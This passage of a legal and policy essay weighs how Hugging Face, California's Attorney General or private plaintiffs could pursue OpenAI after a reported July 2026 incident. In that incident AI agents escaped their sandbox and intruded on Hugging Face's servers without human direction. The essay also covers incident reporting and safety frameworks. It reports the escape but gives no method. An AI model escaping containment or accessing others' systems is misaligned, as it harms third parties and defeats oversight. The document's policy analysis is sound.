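Hugging Face is the company with the most obvious private claim over the July 2026 intrusion, but the Associated Press mentions no suit by it in its account of OpenAI's legal troubles. Hugging Face may have settled its losses privately or may prefer to stay on good terms with a large AI developer.

It would have a difficult case. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue for losses of at least $5,000, but the intruder must have gained access intentionally, and OpenAI says no human directed its agents to do this. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under that act. A negligence claim would also be difficult, because California courts usually don't let a business recover purely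 financial losses that way. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage.

Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its servers, which are its property. Even if it won, it might recover only the cost of cleaning up. Bonta is suing to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would do more to protect future victims.

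### Which design answers which failure

Changing who enforces the law would not help with events below the reporting threshold, and most events in 2026 were probably below it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that theft of a model and loss of control should be reportable even if they cause no harm. They object that present laws make a company decide whether an event involved deception and greater catastrophic risk before reporting it, even though the report is meant to help officials find that out. They would keep the first report short, and let an agency write detailed rules and demand more information afterwards.

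That second step matters because a California report need not explain how hard the escape was or whether the company had ignored earlier warnings. A private plaintiff could force a company to file a report and still learn very little, whereas an agency with investigative powers could ask for those details.

Employees with whistleblower protection and outside evaluators are more useful than a right to sue when the enforcer would otherwise never hear of an incident. If the fine is smaller than what a company gains by hiding an incident, the legislature has to raise the fine or let a court take away the profit. A person who is hurt can be compensated through an ordinary injury claim, and a duty to notify customers might prevent the next injury.

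A private right of action fits best when the enforcer knows of a violation and does nothing for a long time, as Texas did with its biometric law. Outsiders must also be able to see the violation. Missed incident reports are a poor match because both the incident and the report are secret. A company's failure to follow its safety framework is a better match. The Midas Project, for example, based its complaint on two documents that OpenAI had published, and a judge could have read both.

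A citizen suit over frameworks could start with a notice to the Attorney General, who would have 60 days to sue or publish a reason for declining. Penalties could go to the state, limited to one per breach. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, this would have produced either a public explanation or a case about what the framework's ambiguous sentence meant. OpenAI might well have won, but other developers would have learned how precisely they had to write their frameworks.
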